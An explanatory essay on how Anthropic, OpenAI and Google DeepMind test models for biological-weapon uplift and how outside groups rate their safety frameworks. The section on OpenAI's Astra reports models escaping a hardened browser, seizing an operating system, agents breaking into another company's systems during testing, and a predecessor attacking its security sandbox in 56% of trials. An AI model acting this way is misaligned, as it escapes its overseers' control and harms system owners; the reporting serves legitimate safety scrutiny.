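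Five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid accurately to keeping cells alive and producing a virus. Participants got safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' usual safety filters, known as classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

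The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results were somewhat better for the chatbots. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with a chatbot succeeded, against 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. People with a chatbot also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the chatbot group got that far. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a chatbot made success at a typical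 task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62.

So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete them. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

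The models that Hong and colleagues tested included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had felt unable to clear. Their result suggests that the model gave the average novice little help, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong to be careful. An effect of two and a half times is within the plausible range, and a company worried about a rare attacker cares more about the most capable users than about the average one.

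The trial also suggests why high test scores had been misleading. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

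Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made a real project harder. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer. The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because participants spent most of their time with models from before August 2025, and no public trial of this size has repeated the experiment with newer ones.

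### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped testing whether its best models could help novices with known weapons, a threshold it now calls CB-1. It treats these models as having reached CB-1 and applies the corresponding safeguards. Its tests now focus mainly on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called Anthropic's May revision of this threshold a weakening. The old version covered significant help to threat actors in general. The new one is strictly harder to reach, and it assumes that a lack of world-leading specialists is the only obstacle that matters. If that assumption is wrong, a model could help with a novel weapon in some other way without crossing the threshold.

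In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is close to Mowshowitz's description of the old threshold, so Mythos 5 might have crossed it.

Anthropic offers its largest models in two forms. Claude Fable is for everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The safeguards also hinder ordinary scientists. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, partly because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like normal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that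 the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August. It still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the most detailed account of the company's current method. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1% for experts. Anthropic concluded from this and other automated tests only that the model "may" have crossed CB-1, and wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident.

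Anthropic tested for CB-2 mainly with human experts. Specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models on a plan to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists' plans, which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the microbiologists lacked.

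Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. It found that the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees with this conclusion but finds the evidence thin. Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test of biological design had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model, so the model might have done better with more. They were most concerned that Anthropic had reported no independent check of its biological and chemical findings before release, although it had given outside groups access to test other risks. Such a check would be especially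 useful here because the findings depend so much on a few people's opinions.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model again treats it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biological tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

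Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The results had gone up again. Anthropic's graders, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In each of two exercises, at least 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

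Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed CB-2, but he wanted to know what number would have led Anthropic to decide that it had. Stein-Perlman had asked all three companies much the same question 17 months earlier. Mowshowitz expected that someone would eventually find a way around the weaknesses on which Anthropic's judgement relies, and he was not convinced that these tests would give warning beforehand.

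## What METR, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch found in the frameworks as a whole

Good biological tests would not be enough if the framework left out a major danger, or if the company could drop its promises when they became inconvenient. Several outside groups have examined the frameworks as a whole.

### METR's comparisons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published three editions of its comparison of the frameworks. The first, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024), covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR looked for elements the frameworks shared, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and quoted the relevant passages. The shared risks were biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that copies itself or automates AI research.

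By March 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, and METR's March edition (2025) checked whether the nine newcomers had the same parts. In METR's December edition (2025), all twelve described safeguards for released models, nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. Eleven named biological weapons in some form. The exception was Cohere, whose framework concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Only OpenAI and Nvidia covered manipulation in March, and only Google DeepMind and Nvidia did in December.

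The companies define their biological thresholds differently. A model reaches Amazon's if it would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, whereas Microsoft gives a Medium grade to a model that offers an expert some help with a known one. xAI requires its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But that measures how often the model refuses, so a model capable of answering every question could still pass.

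METR describes the frameworks and does not grade them. The agreement of eleven companies is only weak evidence that biology belongs on the list, because they did not reach that view independently. METR itself introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its framework, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

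### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, graded the frameworks in July 2025, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, according to TIME. It scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for something the company did not mention to 100% for something it handled in an exemplary way (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's longer account, gives Anthropic 34% and the other two the same scores as before.

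The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. To score well, a company would have to publish risk models, which trace step by step how each harm could happen. It would also have to state its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. One example in the paper is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage.

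No company has stated anything like that. On setting a tolerance, Anthropic scored 7%, OpenAI 16% and Google DeepMind 4%. OpenAI earned some credit for putting figures on severe harm, but it does not say what probability of that harm it would accept. This matters for biology because, if Anthropic can say only that a model "may" help novices make a weapon, outsiders need to know how high a probability of that it would accept.

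All three companies scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk before release. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised a dedicated workstream for finding new risk categories. Its current framework omits that promise, although nothing suggests that its list of risk categories is now complete.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than they had in SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024. Anthropic lost points partly because it had weakened its commitment on insider threats days before releasing the Claude 4 models. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, called this "very bad process." He said Google's score was low because it made few solid commitments, despite doing some good safety research.

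Part of the fall came from a change of method. In 2024 SaferAI also considered research papers and other public documents, but in 2025 it assessed only the frameworks. This probably lowered Google's score more than most, so the drop does not show that its safety work got worse. Google DeepMind told TIME that the ratings did not cover all its efforts.

SaferAI has firmer evidence about Google's September 2025 revision. Stelling and colleagues found that several definitions had become vaguer, although Google had said the revision sharpened them. The earlier CBRN thresholds mentioned scientific protocols and self-replicating agents, whereas the new one refers to "uplift in reference scenarios." Google also removed the example of a doubling in the pace of progress from its threshold for AI research.

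A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score only 54%. SaferAI set a standard that no AI company has met, so a score of 35% is less damning than it sounds. The companies could still improve a good deal by copying one another, especially on governance, where the best existing practices would together score 75%. On risk analysis they would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

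### One criterion in detail

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company justifies leaving risks out. A company can meet it by covering all the main risks in the research literature, including manipulation, and by breaking loss of control down into more specific dangers. Otherwise it needs strong reasons for each omission, backed by research, its own published analysis or named outside experts. It earns further credit for saying what would lead it to add an omitted risk.

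All three companies scored 10% in July 2025, according to a Future of Life Institute table (2025). In the longer paper, Anthropic scores 25%, OpenAI 50% and Google DeepMind still 10%. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing its criteria for including a risk, but object that it does not explain why the excluded risks fail them. OpenAI removed persuasion without explaining why it fails the criteria.

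OpenAI had not rewritten its framework in the meantime, so its jump from 10% to 50% must come from a change in the grading. Google's 10% is also hard to understand, because according to the same paper, Google is the only company to cover all four suggested risk areas, and it breaks loss of control down into parts, which seems to be what the criterion asks for.

The overall scores change less than the scores on individual criteria. This criterion counts for 5% of the total, so the change added two points to OpenAI's overall score. OpenAI's score on another criterion, publishing its risk models, fell from 75% to 25%, which took two points off the total. Because scores on individual criteria change this much, a gap of one or two points between Anthropic and OpenAI overall means very little.

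Scores based on documents also cannot show what a company does in practice, which may be more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, despite having committed to share test results. The criteria do not measure how good a commitment is, so a company could set a biological threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for describing it clearly. SaferAI's method therefore could not be used to test Mowshowitz's argument that Anthropic weakened its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

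### Two broader scorecards

The latest index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on 37 indicators, which cover current harms, governance and information sharing as well as safety frameworks. In July 2026 its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. For the frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, the same order as in SaferAI's grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments.

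Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch also had a scorecard, which rated different parts of each company's safety work and weighted them by how much he thought each mattered. The results could differ sharply from SaferAI's. By Stelling and colleagues' account, he gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Meta had written the more explicit framework, but broader assessments also counted things like safety research. SaferAI's ranking is the better guide to what a company has promised, while Stein-Perlman's is probably better for judging how careful it is. His scorecard ended in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the events of 2026.

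### Whether the frameworks neglected other dangers

When OpenAI released its rewritten framework in April 2025, Stein-Perlman also pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. The biology safeguards protect against malicious users and thieves.

SaferAI also scored the companies higher for their safeguards against misuse, such as a person asking a model for help with a weapon, than for their measures against loss of control, where a model does harm by itself. All three companies scored 40% on misuse. On loss of control, Anthropic scored 14%, OpenAI 30% and Google DeepMind 22%.

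OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing ways to exploit them, without human help. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

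OpenAI could watch Astra break into real software on OpenAI's own machines, but no such direct demonstration is possible in biology. A company will therefore find it easier to declare a cyber threshold crossed, so cyber reaching Critical first does not prove that it is more dangerous than biology.

The charge of neglect is also unfair to OpenAI on cyber risks. The company had tracked cybersecurity since 2023, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The charge fits Anthropic better. Until February 2026, its framework listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation, according to GovAI, less than six months before OpenAI's first warning about Astra. Anthropic still has cyber safeguards on its models, but its framework no longer has an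 entry that calls for them.

The critics were largely right about misaligned models. OpenAI decided that Astra needed safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after AI agents in one of its security tests broke into another company's systems. In August, OpenAI called for an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework and acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models use tools. It estimated that the expanded monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

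Safeguards against a would-be bioterrorist can mostly wait until a model's release, because he cannot use it before then unless he steals it. But a model that attacks computers by itself can do damage while the company is still testing it.

OpenAI has some evidence that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave both models very hard or impossible tasks, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Misuse remains a problem, because Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, though OpenAI has further protections behind the refusals.

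### How binding the commitments are

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

The argument for this clause is reasonable. An attacker who can get help from an unguarded model doesn't need to get past OpenAI's safeguards, so keeping them would inconvenience legitimate users for little benefit. The danger is that companies could keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival slows this but doesn't prevent it, because a company can be more careful than a very careless rival and still be careless. Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in Anthropic's version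 2.2, and Google added one in September 2025. Anthropic's original framework had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency."

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that and divided the safeguards into two groups. Anthropic will apply the first group whatever its rivals do, including at least its ASL-3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The second group contains recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model. Anthropic says it will try to advance these but does not promise to meet them alone.

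One of Anthropic's reasons came from biological testing. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal that persuaded other companies and governments to act. But the quick biological tests could no longer show that the risk was low, nor could they show that it was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results came in. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without government help.

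It also argued that if Anthropic paused and others did not, Anthropic would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, while less careful companies took the lead. Any company could use this argument to justify continuing, however great the danger. The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis and give their own views in it, at first disliked the change. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy's clause about rivals had allowed it to avoid doing so. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about the constraints than to make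 a promise it would not keep.

They also pointed to a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave the company a reason not to make the declaration. Version 3.0 reduces that incentive, but it also makes the declaration matter less. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic's own commitment for chemical and biological weapons is to keep at least the ASL-3 protections it already had. Deciding that a model could help create a novel weapon would therefore not by itself have obliged the company to add stronger protections.

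In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself publicly against them, and to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Williams and Freund valued the reports but objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires outside review of a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the report's public version.

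The promises lack force on their own, but California can now fine a large AI company up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet their legal obligations, so the fines may not apply to promises that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework.
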